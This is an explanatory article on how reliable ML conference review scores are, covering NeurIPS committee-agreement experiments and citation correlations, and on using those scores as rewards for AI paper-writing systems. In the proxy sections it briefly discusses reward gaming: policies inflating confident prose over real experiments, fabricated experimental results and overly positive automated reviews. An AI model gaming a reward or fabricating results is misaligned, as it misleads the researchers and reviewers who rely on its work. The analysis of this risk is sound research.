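# Peer review scores as a reward signal for AI-generated research

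## How papers are scored and how a score becomes a reward

In peer review, researchers assess the work of others in their field, usually to decide whether a journal or conference should publish it. Machine learning researchers publish mainly at large annual conferences, including the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Reviewers at these conferences write comments on each paper and give it review scores, which are numbers that rate the whole paper or one aspect of it. Some developers of AI systems that write research papers use such scores, or models that predict them, to train their systems or to choose among drafts. Whether this improves the research depends on what the scores measure, which in turn depends on how reviewers decide them.

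### From submission to decision

Authors had to submit papers to ICLR 2026 by September 24, 2025. Reviewers bid on papers and had until November 1 to write their reviews, which authors could read from November 11. ICLR asked each reviewer to answer four questions before recommending acceptance or rejection: what problem the paper tackles, whether the approach is well motivated and well placed in the literature, whether correct and rigorous results support the claims, and whether the work adds knowledge valuable to the community. Reviewers did not have to read the supplementary material.

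Several people review each paper independently. At NeurIPS 2021, 99.7% of submissions had at least three reviews when authors first saw them (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). ICLR (2026) counted 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers for 19,525 valid submissions, or about four reviews per paper.

A reviewer fills in a form with space for a summary, strengths, weaknesses and questions, followed by numerical scores. The overall rating is a single number that sums up the reviewer's recommendation. Most current forms also have criterion scores, each for one aspect of the paper. The details vary by conference and year.

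| Conference | Criterion scores | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2021 | None (reviewers discussed originality, quality, clarity and significance in prose) | 1 to 10 |
| ICLR 2024 | Soundness, presentation, contribution | 1 to 10 |
| ICML 2026 | Soundness, presentation, significance, originality, each 1 to 4 | 1 to 6 |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Quality, clarity, significance, originality, each 1 to 4 | 1 to 6 |

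ICML defines soundness as whether the claims are well supported, the proofs correct and the experiments well designed. Presentation covers the writing and the discussion of earlier work. Significance covers the importance of the problem and how likely others are to build on the result, and originality covers the new insight the work provides. ICML tells reviewers to judge soundness separately from impact, since a modest paper can be entirely correct. At NeurIPS the meaning of a criterion also depends on the kind of contribution the authors claim, so a 3 for quality does not mean the same thing on every paper. For instance, NeurIPS tells reviewers not to penalize a theory paper for lacking experiments, and it sets a high bar for significance and originality when the contribution is a negative result.

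The overall rating mixes all of these together. On the ICML form, a paper can get a 2, or "reject", for technical flaws, weak evaluation, or writing so poor that nobody can follow its key claims. The 2021 NeurIPS form also defined several of its grades relative to other papers. A 9 meant that a paper was in the top 15% of accepted papers, and a 6 meant that it was marginally above the acceptance threshold, so a reviewer who gave a 6 was partly estimating where the threshold would fall that year.

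Reviewers also rate their own confidence from 1 to 5. On the current NeurIPS and ICML forms, only reviewers who choose 5 declare that they carefully checked the mathematics and other details. By choosing 3, "fairly confident", a reviewer declares that they did not check these carefully.

Authors then reply to the reviews. ICLR lets them revise the paper during the discussion, while NeurIPS accepts only written responses and judges the original submission. Reviewers can change their scores after reading the reply, so one review may have an initial and a final rating. At ICLR 2026, however, the organizers reset every score to its value before the authors' replies. Someone had exploited a flaw in the review platform to obtain and release the identities of authors and reviewers, and reports of threats and attempted collusion had followed. After the reset, new area chairs had to infer how the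 discussions would have ended.

An area chair weighs a paper's reviews, rather than just averaging the scores, and recommends acceptance or rejection. NeurIPS tells its area chairs not to focus too much on the scores, to read the comments carefully, and to judge the quality of each review for themselves rather than rely on the reviewer's stated confidence. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* says that area chairs' judgment largely determines the program. Senior area chairs then compare decisions across area chairs to keep the standard consistent. Scores still have much influence on decisions, and the NeurIPS handbook says that unanimous reviewers are only rarely overruled.

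NeurIPS, CVPR and ICLR each accept about a quarter of submissions. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 5,290 acceptances out of 21,575 valid submissions, or 24.52%. The Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026) reports 4,089 out of 16,092 for CVPR, the main computer vision conference. ICLR accepted 27.4% of valid submissions for 2026, but authors withdrew 5,042 of those submissions before a decision. Of the 13,763 papers that reached a decision, ICLR accepted 39%.

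### Why the scores are attractive as training data

All three conferences run their reviewing on OpenReview, a web platform that can publish the papers, reviews, replies and decisions afterwards, and each conference decides how much to make public. ICLR releases all of its review data, including the data for rejected papers, which eventually appear with their authors' names. NeurIPS and ICML publish the reviews of accepted papers, but those of a rejected paper only if its authors agree. A dataset built from NeurIPS or ICML alone would therefore consist mostly of accepted papers, making it a poor basis for teaching a model to recognize papers that should be rejected.

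Machine learning gives developers a large set of examples that pair the full text of a paper with the scores several experts gave it, and few other fields of science offer anything comparable. In *CycleResearcher*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) assembled 4,991 papers from ICLR 2024 with more than 16,000 reviews, including the scores for soundness, presentation and contribution and the overall rating. In *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) list one collection of 79,000 expert reviews and another with 99,000 reviews of 27,000 papers.

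### Policies, reward models and selection

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, the output is given a numerical score called the reward, and training adjusts the model slightly to make high-reward outputs more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, and here it writes research ideas or papers. A model that assigns rewards is called a reward model. Some tasks do not need one because a simple check determines the reward, such as whether a chess program won, whether software passed its tests, or whether a proof checker accepted a formal proof.

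Developers do not have to train on the number directly. They can have the policy write several drafts from one prompt and keep the best and the worst as a preference pair, which is a record that one output is better than another. Training then makes the better draft more probable relative to the worse one. Weng and colleagues built their pairs from three drafts each. For a prompt *x*, a preferred draft *y_w* and a rejected draft *y_l*, the main term of the quantity that their training minimizes is

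$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Here π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the policy assigns to a draft, and |*y*| is the draft's length, included so that long and short drafts can be compared fairly. The logistic function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, β sets the scale, and γ is a margin by which the preferred draft should lead. The expression shrinks as the policy favours *y_w* more. The review scores only determine which draft is *y_w* and which is *y_l*, so, other things equal, two drafts that scored 5.4 and 5.3 affect the policy as much as two that scored 8 and 3.

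Best-of-*n* selection requires no training. A developer generates *n* candidates, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one. The policy doesn't change, but the output depends more heavily on the scores as *n* grows.

### Three routes from score to reward

The most direct method is to send the policy's papers to human reviewers and use their ratings as the reward. This is slow and yields few scores. ICLR's 2026 calendar put seven weeks between the submission deadline and the first reviews. Three drafts for each of the 4,152 prompts that Weng and colleagues collected would come to about 12,500 papers, nearly two-thirds of the total ICLR received that year. A conference would not take them. For 2027, ICLR has limited each author to 20 submissions, and to only one on which no author is qualified to review. A developer could hire reviewers privately, but every draft would take several experts'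 time. Human scores are therefore practical for judging a few finished papers but hardly for guiding a long training run.

Developers can instead train a reward model to predict reviewers' scores for past papers from the papers' text. Wu and colleagues trace such work back to models from before 2023 that predicted a paper's acceptance or rating from its text and other features. Later systems fine-tune an existing language model, training it further on papers and their reviews. The reward model in CycleResearcher writes reviews by several imagined reviewers, from the harshest to the most generous, and the average of their overall ratings becomes the reward.

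The easiest method, which needs no collection of reviews, is to give a general-purpose language model the paper and a conference's review form and instructions, and have it fill in the form. The AI Scientist, a 2024 system that writes machine-learning papers from start to finish, scored its output this way. These scores are only loosely linked to human judgment, because nobody has fitted them to the scores that human reviewers give. Wu and colleagues note that prompted models tend to write generic, overly positive reviews, and cite this as a reason researchers turned to fine-tuning.

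An automated reviewer is a language model that reads a paper and returns a written review and scores. It may be trained for the task or only prompted. Conference reviewing is too slow to score the thousands of drafts in a training loop, but either kind of automated reviewer can do it.

### The case for review scores, and the proxy problem

The first argument for using these scores is that no program can measure a paper's quality. Citations and later influence come closer to what people care about, but they take years to accumulate. Reviews arrive within months, usually from people who work in the field. They also cover the whole paper, whereas software tests can show that code runs but not whether the experiment answered the question or whether the question was worth asking. ICML advises reviewers to verify proofs and check that the experiments actually test the hypotheses, so a reviewer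 who follows this advice examines the substance of the work.

Expert opinion may be the right standard for part of what reviewers judge. ICLR calls a paper's correctness mostly objective, though sometimes very laborious to verify, and its significance "entirely subjective", a matter of a research community's collective taste. If significance is largely what informed researchers find important, then asking them is close to measuring it directly. A model fitted to thousands of reviews might also smooth out the quirks of individual reviewers. These are good reasons to expect the scores to contain some information about quality, and they are strongest when people use the scores as they always have, to sort papers that other people wrote.

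A review score used as a reward is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing one wants. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. This happens because a proxy often depends on a correlation that optimization can break. Among papers by human authors, clear writing and a full set of experiments may go along with careful work because the same careful people produce both. A language model can produce the clear writing and the tables of results without the work. ICLR describes current AI systems as able to generate "paper-shaped objects" for users who cannot verify any of the main claims. To save time, CycleResearcher's developers had the policy make up its experimental results during training, so the reward could reflect only how the paper read. Human authors also respond to such incentives, and NeurIPS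 warns reviewers that some may have adjusted their wording to get a favourable result from a language model.

How much this spoils the reward depends on three things. The first is how noisy the scores are, meaning how much a paper's rating would change with a different set of reviewers. NeurIPS has measured this twice by sending a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. The second is whether the scores, once the noise averages out, track true and important findings or fashionable topics, positive results and good prose. The third is what the policy can change easily. If a better experiment and a more confident abstract each add half a point, but the experiment takes a month of computing and the abstract takes a second, training will produce confident abstracts.

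## How far two sets of reviewers agree on the same papers

NeurIPS ran experiments with duplicate committees in 2014 and 2021. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

### The 2014 experiment

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence describe the experiment they ran as program chairs of NeurIPS 2014. They picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each to two committees. They divided the reviewers between the committees at random and the area chairs by hand, so that both committees covered the same range of expertise. The area chairs knew which papers were duplicates, but the reviewers did not. Authors replied to each set of reviews separately, and the conference accepted a paper if either committee recommended accepting it.

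Before the results came in, Cortes predicted that the committees would disagree on 25% of the papers, and Lawrence predicted 20%. The median public forecast was around 30%.

Four papers dropped out before the process finished. Of the remaining 166, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. The first committee alone accepted 21, and the second alone accepted 22. The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers, a disagreement rate of 25.9%.

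That was close to what people expected, but the committees agreed less on the papers that got in. Accept consistency is the share of one committee's accepted papers that a second, independent committee also accepts. The second committee accepted 22 of the first committee's 43 papers (51%), and the first accepted 22 of the second's 44 (50%). Each committee rejected about half of the other's accepted papers, but the disagreement rate across all submissions is much lower because most were rejected by both committees, and every shared rejection counts as agreement. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would disagree on 37.5% of them and have an accept consistency of 25%. The real committees had about a third fewer disagreements, and their accept consistency was twice as high.

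Accept consistency depends only on the accepted papers, so a sample of 166 gives an imprecise estimate of it. Using a Bayesian analysis of only the numbers of shared acceptances, shared rejections and split decisions, Cortes and Lawrence estimate that it lies between about 38% and 64% (the paper's conclusion gives 62% as the upper end).

### The 2021 experiment

Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the test as program chairs in 2021, when NeurIPS had more than five times as many submissions. They again duplicated a random tenth of the papers, gave each one twice the usual number of reviewers, and split those reviewers at random between the two copies. The two area chairs on a paper reported to different senior area chairs. This time the area chairs did not know about the duplication either. OpenReview gave the copies ID numbers from withdrawn abstracts so that the numbering would not reveal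 them. Authors learned they were in the experiment just before their reviews arrived.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers compared | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by one and rejected by the other | 43 | 203 |
| Rejected by both | 101 | 462 |
| Withdrawn by authors after the reviews | not counted | 118 |
| Disagreement rate | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement rate if decisions were random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
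| Accept consistency, both committees pooled | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Correlation between the committees' mean scores | 0.55 | 0.586 |

The results closely match those of 2014, so the conference's growth had not made its decisions visibly more arbitrary. The disagreement rate was slightly lower in 2021, partly because the chairs included the 118 withdrawn papers in the denominator. Huang (2026) notes in *The Review Lottery* that these papers could not produce a disagreement, because their authors withdrew both copies. Excluding them raises the rate to 203 out of 764, or 26.6%, and leaves accept consistency unchanged.

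Many of the disagreements concerned papers near the threshold. Area chairs were able to mark recommendations that could move up or down a level. If opposite decisions count as consistent when either area chair marked theirs as one that could switch between acceptance and rejection, the disagreement rate falls to 16.0%. Even this generous count leaves about 70% of the disagreements. In 24 cases, each committee was unanimous but they reached opposite decisions, so a unanimous set of reviews is weaker evidence about a paper than it looks.

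The committees also disagreed about which papers to flag for ethics review, though this might seem less a matter of taste. One set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but they had only three papers in common.

In the NeurIPS data, separate discussions within the two committees hardly brought their scores closer together. The correlation between their mean scores, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, was 0.575 when authors first saw the reviews and 0.586 at the end. Reviewers within one committee do move towards each other. Huang cites a study of ICLR in which disagreement among a paper's reviewers fell by 9 to 10% after the authors replied.

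Authors did not treat the two copies equally, which is the main weakness of the 2021 design. Some told the chairs that they would write a detailed reply only for the copy with the higher scores, and for 50 papers, authors commented only on that copy. This could have made the two decisions more likely to differ. However, NeurIPS accepted only two of those 50 papers, so commenting on only one copy explains very few of the 203 disagreements.

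### Splitting a score into its parts

Disagreement between reviewers can arise because some are harsher than others, or because they think differently about a particular paper. Cortes and Lawrence had a way to separate the two. NeurIPS program chairs had for years adjusted scores for differences in how reviewers read the ten-point scale, and for 2014 they used a model in which the score that reviewer *j* gives paper *i* is a sum of three parts:

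$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here *f_i* is the part of the score that all reviewers of the paper share. The offset *b_j* is how generous or harsh the reviewer is, and it is the same for every paper they score. The remainder, ε_ij, is the reviewer's individual opinion of the paper. Cortes and Lawrence fitted the model to about 6,000 scores from 1,474 reviewers and estimated variances of 1.28 for the shared part, 0.24 for the offset and 1.27 for individual opinion. The offset therefore accounts for about 9% of the variance in raw scores, and the rest is split almost evenly between the shared part and individual opinion.

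Cortes and Lawrence call the shared part "objective quality", but the model estimates it only from agreement between reviewers, whatever their reasons for agreeing. If every reviewer favoured long papers, *f_i* would include that preference.

Once the chairs subtract the offsets, the scores of two reviewers of the same paper should correlate at 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27), or 0.50. This is the source of the often-repeated claim that half of a review score is subjective. A committee's mean score should be more reliable than that, since individual opinions partly cancel when several people's scores are averaged. With three reviewers, the variance due to individual opinion shrinks to a third, and the mean scores of two committees should correlate at

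$$\frac{1.28}{1.28 + 1.27/3} \approx 0.75$$

The two 2014 committees' mean scores correlated at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.065. The model predicts 0.75 for committee means, about three standard errors higher. Cortes and Lawrence describe the result as consistent with the model's 0.50, but that is its prediction for single reviewers.

The same formula can estimate the correlation between single reviewers from the correlation between group means. If the means of three reviewers correlate at 0.55, two single reviewers should correlate at about 0.29. For the 2021 correlation of 0.586, Huang gets 0.32 if each committee had three reviewers and 0.26 if it had four, which seems to have been the usual number. On this evidence, two independent reviewers would share about 30% of the variation in their scores, and the familiar figure of one half is too high.

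The two estimates probably differ because nine papers in ten had only one committee, so the model mostly compares reviewers who worked under the same area chair. Anything that makes those reviewers agree, but would not recur in a new committee, counts as shared quality in the model. For instance, an area chair might recruit people with a similar outlook. Discussion can have the same effect if the scores were recorded after it, as Huang argues about scores at ICLR. Some of the gap in 2014 may also be chance, given the small sample, although the 2021 correlation is similar and comes from five times as many papers.

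### From correlated scores to shared decisions

It is possible to check whether noise of this size is enough to explain why half the accepted papers change. Suppose that the two committees' mean scores, in standardized units *S*₁ and *S*₂, follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, and that each committee accepts the top share *a* of papers, meaning those above some threshold *t*. The probability that both committees accept a paper is

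$$P(S_1>t,\,S_2>t)=a^2+\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_0^{\rho}\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}\exp\left(-\frac{t^2}{1+r}\right)dr$$

*a*² is the share of papers that both sets of reviewers would accept by chance, and the integral adds the agreement due to the correlation. Dividing the sum by *a* gives the accept consistency. NeurIPS accepted about 23% of papers in 2014, so *t* is 0.74 standard deviations above the mean. The figures below are calculated from this formula and do not appear in either NeurIPS paper.

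| Correlation between committee means | Accept consistency | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random decisions) | 23% | 35% |
| 0.55 (observed in 2014) | 49% | 23% |
| 0.75 (predicted by the score model) | 62% | 17% |
| 0.90 | 76% | 11% |

Cortes and Lawrence got nearly the same answer for their model by simulation. With three reviewers per paper and half of each score subjective, they found an accept consistency of around 63% (61% and 62% elsewhere in the paper). They note that this is within the wide margin of error around the observed 50%, and suggest that their simulation may be somewhat optimistic because it leaves out the discussions behind the decisions. A simpler explanation is the observed correlation of 0.55, which implies an accept consistency of 49%, or 52% using the committees' actual acceptance rate of 26% for the duplicated papers. The observed figure was 50.6%.

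The calculation also works for 2021, when a correlation of 0.586 and an acceptance rate of 22.7% imply 51%, close to the observed 49.4%. Huang puts the 95% confidence interval for the observed figure at 43% to 55%, which excludes 62%. The noise in the mean scores is therefore about large enough to produce the inconsistency in the decisions, even if area chairs added little noise of their own.

Adding reviewers would increase agreement between committees, but slowly. Each committee would need about nine reviewers to reach a correlation of 0.90, and so an accept consistency of 76%, if single reviewers correlated at 0.50. If single reviewers correlated at 0.29, as the 2014 committees' results imply, each committee would need about 22.

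The consistency of accept decisions depends on the conference's acceptance threshold. Developers who build preference pairs from scores care more about whether a second committee would put two papers in the same order. If scores are normally distributed and the two committees' scores have correlation ρ, the chance of a reversal is 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π. This is 30% for two random submissions at the 2021 correlation, and about 40% when the scores come from two individual reviewers who correlate at 0.3. Two drafts written from one prompt will usually differ less than two random submissions, so reversals should be more common among them.

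Some developers allow for this when they evaluate a reward model. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) uses the agreement among human reviewers on pairs of papers as the benchmark for its test set, rather than treating 100% as the score a perfect reward model would get. The pairs are drawn from 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences.

### Estimates for ICLR since 2017

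According to Huang, an independent researcher, the two NeurIPS experiments are still the only direct measurements of how often a different committee would change a decision. Huang tries to estimate this for ICLR from its public reviews, which cover 36,113 papers from 2017 to 2025 but only one committee per paper. Huang first fits a model that divides the variation in scores between the papers and the reviewers, then uses it to simulate two sets of reviewers for each paper. A rule fitted to ICLR's actual decisions turns the simulated scores into decisions.

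In this model, differences between papers account for 38% to 58% of the variation in scores, depending on the year. With the number of reviewers that ICLR used, the simulated committees disagree on 20 to 25% of the papers. For 2025, with four reviewers per committee, they disagree on 24%, and the second committee accepts 66% of the papers that the first accepts. This accept consistency is higher than at NeurIPS, partly because ICLR accepts a larger share of the papers that reach a decision, which raises accept consistency even when reviewers are no more reliable.

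The estimates are probably too favourable. Huang tested the method against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, using ICLR's 2021 scores and NeurIPS's acceptance rate. With four reviewers, the method gave a disagreement rate of 21.9%, compared with 26.6% in the experiment. The simulated committees' mean scores correlated at 0.67, compared with 0.59 for the real committees. When Huang also let chance affect the final decisions, the disagreement rate rose to 25.7%, so randomness at the area-chair stage could also explain the gap. The test would have accepted a model in which reviewers were about twice as noisy, so it has little power to rule out noisier reviewers.

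Huang finds no robust trend in disagreement over the nine years. If every simulated committee has two reviewers, disagreement rises by about 0.6 percentage points a year, but about two-thirds of the rise comes from the growing share of authors who withdraw their papers before a decision. The main figures are exploratory because Huang registered the analysis plan after fitting the model.

### Journals and grant funders

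Reviewers in other fields agree about as little. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies of reviewer agreement covering 19,443 manuscripts. Most of the studies reported an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between manuscripts. It averaged 0.34, or 0.23 when larger studies counted for more. In a simple model, this measure equals the correlation between two single reviewers, so it is comparable to the figure of about 0.3 for NeurIPS.

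The true figure may be nearer the lower one, because small studies tended to report higher agreement. Bornmann and colleagues attribute this to publication bias, with small studies being published mainly when they found high agreement. They found no significant difference between disciplines, which counts against the idea that reviewers in the natural sciences agree more because they share more theory.

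Other studies in the meta-analysis compared recommendations using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when reviewers agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Their average kappa was 0.17. Applying the same formula to the NeurIPS decision tables gives 0.33 for 2014 and 0.34 for 2021. These figures should be higher than those for pairs of reviewers because they compare the decisions of whole committees with an area chair.

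Grant reviewers assess plans instead of finished papers, but their agreement is similar. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The intraclass correlation for a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. Averaging the three to five reviews an application typically received raised it to between 0.50 and 0.65. The funders would have needed 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability. Hesselberg and colleagues also cite a value of 0.26 for the Austrian Science Fund, where Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2012), in *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants*, analysed 23,414 ratings. Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding (2017), in *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, list values of 0.19, 0.21 and 0.23 from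 other studies. They also mention two studies with higher agreement, one of which put the reliability of individual reviewers at 0.80.

The Norwegian data also show that reviewers' harshness or leniency accounts for little of their disagreement. Stable differences between reviewers explained only 3.1% of the variation in how much they disagreed. Correcting every reviewer's scores for general leniency or strictness would have reduced disagreement by about 1.5%. This is consistent with the small offset variance in the 2014 NeurIPS model. A developer can estimate a reviewer's harshness and subtract it, but most of the disagreement will remain.

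One of the four funders, the Foundation Dam, had both the smallest average gap between its reviewers' scores and the lowest intraclass correlation. Its scores covered a narrow range, so even modest disagreement between reviewers obscured the differences between applications. Reliability therefore depends on which papers are compared as well as on who reviews them. The NeurIPS correlations cover submissions across the full range of quality, and the same reviewers would have lower correlations on a batch of similar papers.

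### Taste, chance and missed errors

Some of this disagreement may be legitimate. If one reviewer values a surprising idea and another values thorough experiments, they can both read a paper carefully and score it differently without either making a mistake. When a form asks for one overall rating, each reviewer has to decide how much weight to give each quality, and Cortes and Lawrence suspect that this explains part of the inconsistency. Bornmann and colleagues quote the statistician John Bailar, who regarded too much agreement as a sign that an editor had chosen reviewers who were too alike. They also cite the argument that no scientific field has a settled view of the new work at its frontier.

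There is only weak evidence that reviewers disagree mainly because of ignorance or haste. In the Norwegian study, reviewers chosen for their expertise in an application's subject disagreed about 15% more than other reviewers did, although funders may have sent them the harder cases. More in-depth reviews were associated with about 6% less disagreement.

A survey summarized by Beygelzimer and colleagues asked NeurIPS 2021 authors to rank their own submissions by scientific contribution. Co-authors had far more information about their papers than any reviewer, yet they disagreed about which of two was better around a third of the time. Guessing would have produced disagreement half the time. Under the same normal model, that disagreement rate corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 between two co-authors' judgments. One author's papers are probably more alike than random submissions, which lowers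 the correlation.

When the 2021 committees disagreed on a paper, its area chairs could read the other committee's reviews, and some of them explained why the decisions differed. In 48% of responses they called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7% did they think the other committee was right. The responses covered 99 of the 203 papers, and only 18 papers had responses from both committees. Some committees had differed over the value of a contribution or the seriousness of its limitations. In other cases one committee had found a problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work. NeurIPS rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because it judged that each had a fatal flaw.

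When reviewers disagree because their tastes differ, the average of their scores is a reasonable summary of what the field thinks. But if one reviewer finds that the central proof is wrong and gives the paper a 3, while two others miss the mistake and give it an 8, the average is 6.3, above the acceptance threshold on the 2021 scale, even though the reviewer in the minority is right. The NeurIPS score model counts both kinds of disagreement as individual opinion, along with chance, meaning the difference between the scores that one person would give the same paper on two different days. To separate chance from settled taste, reviewers would need to score the same paper twice without remembering their first score, and neither NeurIPS experiment did this.

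Legitimate differences of taste can still make a score unreliable. Hesselberg and colleagues compare a score to a thermometer, whose readings are still useful if two taken moments apart differ by 0.3 °C, but not if they differ by 3 °C, however good the reason. If a new set of reviewers would often reverse a decision, it depends heavily on who reviewed the paper.

More consistent scores would not necessarily be more accurate. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both accept papers according to how many references they contain, and so always agree but make bad decisions. Cortes and Lawrence had no independent record of which papers deserved acceptance, and when they used later citations as a rough substitute, these did not correlate with the scores of accepted papers. They also argue that it can be better for reviewers' mistakes to vary, since a kind of paper that one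 committee misjudges then has a chance with another. Averaging over many reviewers removes individual quirks but keeps any prejudice that most of them hold.

This matters for automated reviewers because they can be very consistent. *APRES* (2026), which describes a system that uses language models to evaluate and revise papers, compared different models' decisions in a test designed to parallel the NeurIPS experiments. The models disagreed less often than the human committees had. Agreement was especially high between models from the same family, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models from one developer probably share much of their training, so they may agree partly because they overlook the same errors.

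## Why scores reject weak papers better than they rank good ones

Cortes and Lawrence looked at the later citations of papers submitted to NeurIPS 2014 and concluded that its reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but poor at identifying good ones. On this view, a low score is evidence of a weak paper, but above a certain level a higher score is little evidence of a better one. This matters when scores are used as a reward, because training keeps pushing a policy toward higher scores even above that level.

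### Citations of accepted and rejected papers

Seven years after the conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up its papers' citation counts in the Semantic Scholar research database. A few papers get most of the citations, so they used log₁₀(1 + citations), which treats a rise from 9 to 99 citations like a rise from 99 to 999. For the 414 accepted papers, this measure had a correlation of 0.051 with the mean review score (standard error 0.049), which is indistinguishable from zero.

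They traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers by searching for similar titles by the same contact author. Among these, the correlation between review scores and citations was 0.22, with a standard error of 0.038. Papers with lower scores tended to get fewer citations, but the scores explain only about 5% of the variation. Some of the exceptions were large, including one rejected paper that has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

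Larger samples suggest that the correlation for accepted papers is small but not zero. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (Hoepner, Eshuijs et al., 2025) compared mean ratings with the logarithm of citations per month, excluding papers with no citations, and found correlations of 0.085 for NeurIPS 2021 and 2022, 0.103 for NeurIPS 2023, and 0.148 for 4,920 ICLR papers. The 2014 estimate is too imprecise to rule out the NeurIPS values.

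### Choosing the top few percent

The 2021 NeurIPS experiment provides a test that does not depend on citations. NeurIPS selects some accepted papers for a talk, called an oral, or a lesser distinction, called a spotlight, and presents the rest only as posters. Among the 882 duplicated papers, one set of committees chose 29 as orals or spotlights and the other chose 25, but they agreed on only three. Of the 48 papers that only one set chose, the other set rejected 26.

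Beygelzimer and colleagues also calculated how the result would change if NeurIPS moved its acceptance threshold. They used the area chairs' notes on which papers could move up or down a level.

| Papers counted as accepted | Acceptance rate | Not chosen by the other committee | Improvement over chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orals and spotlights only | 3.1% | 88.8% | 8% |
| All accepted papers except posters that could move down | 16.0% | 63.2% | 25% |
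| All accepted papers | 22.7% | 50.6% | 35% |
| All accepted papers plus rejected papers that could move up | 34.4% | 42.7% | 35% |

If two committees each picked 3.1% of papers at random, 96.9% of one committee's choices would be missing from the other's list. The actual figure was 88.8%, only 8% better than chance. At the normal threshold, the committees did 35% better than chance, and a looser threshold gave no further improvement.

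Some of this decline would happen with any noisy score, because many papers at the very top were lucky in their reviewers. Under the normal model used above for acceptance decisions, with the observed correlation of 0.586, about 74% of one committee's top 3.1% would be missing from the other's list. The real committees agreed less than that, sharing three papers when the model predicts about seven, but with numbers this small the difference could be chance. Orals and spotlights also depend on more than scores. Senior area chairs and program chairs choose them together and consider whether a paper would interest a broad audience.

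### Objections to the citation evidence

The most serious objection to the 2014 comparison is range restriction. Accepting papers by score leaves a narrow range of scores, which lowers correlations, as it did for the Norwegian funder Foundation Dam. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, give the example of a test for trainee pilots. Its scores correlated at 0.64 with completing the training, but only at 0.18 among the 13% of applicants with the best scores, even though the test was the same.

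Cortes and Lawrence do not correct for this, but it is possible to estimate how much difference it makes. Suppose that scores and log citations follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *r* across all submissions. Let *u* be the standard deviation of scores within one group, divided by the standard deviation across all submissions. The correlation within the group is then

$$r_{\text{group}}=\frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

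If the conference accepts the top quarter of papers by score, *u* is 0.49 for accepted papers and 0.73 for rejected ones. If reviewers judged both groups equally well, an overall correlation of 0.29 would produce a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers, which is what Cortes and Lawrence observed, and 0.15 among accepted papers. The correlation they observed among accepted papers was lower, at 0.051, but chance could account for the difference given the uncertainty in both estimates. The ICLR correlation of 0.148 is almost exactly what the formula predicts, and the later NeurIPS figures are somewhat below it. Range restriction could therefore explain much of the difference between the two groups, and the 2014 data do not show that reviewers are worse at judging accepted papers.

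This matters less to a developer than to a conference chair. A policy's drafts also tend to be alike, so the low correlation within a narrow range applies to them, whatever its cause.

Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality. Lindner and Nakamura argue that scientists often cite papers to persuade readers, and that striking, statistically significant results get more citations than equally relevant null results. Church, Chandrasekar and colleagues (2024), in *Is Peer-Reviewing Worth the Effort?*, note that surveys, datasets and software tools attract many citations because other researchers use them. A careful paper on an unfashionable problem may deserve its high score and still get few citations.

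Some differences in citations between accepted papers are predictable, however, at least for people who know the work as well as its authors do. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) compared papers that the same authors had submitted to ICML 2023 and ranked themselves. The papers they ranked higher got significantly more citations over the next 16 months, among both accepted and rejected papers. Part of that difference may arise because authors promote their favourites more.

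Review scores do not work even as a threshold for rejecting weak papers if the goal is disruptiveness, roughly how far a paper turns later research in a new direction. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) found essentially no correlation between mean review scores and disruptiveness for ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025. Average disruptiveness was almost the same for the 8,586 accepted and 13,716 rejected papers, and rejected papers were slightly more likely to be in the most disruptive tenth (10.3%, compared with 9.5% of accepted papers).

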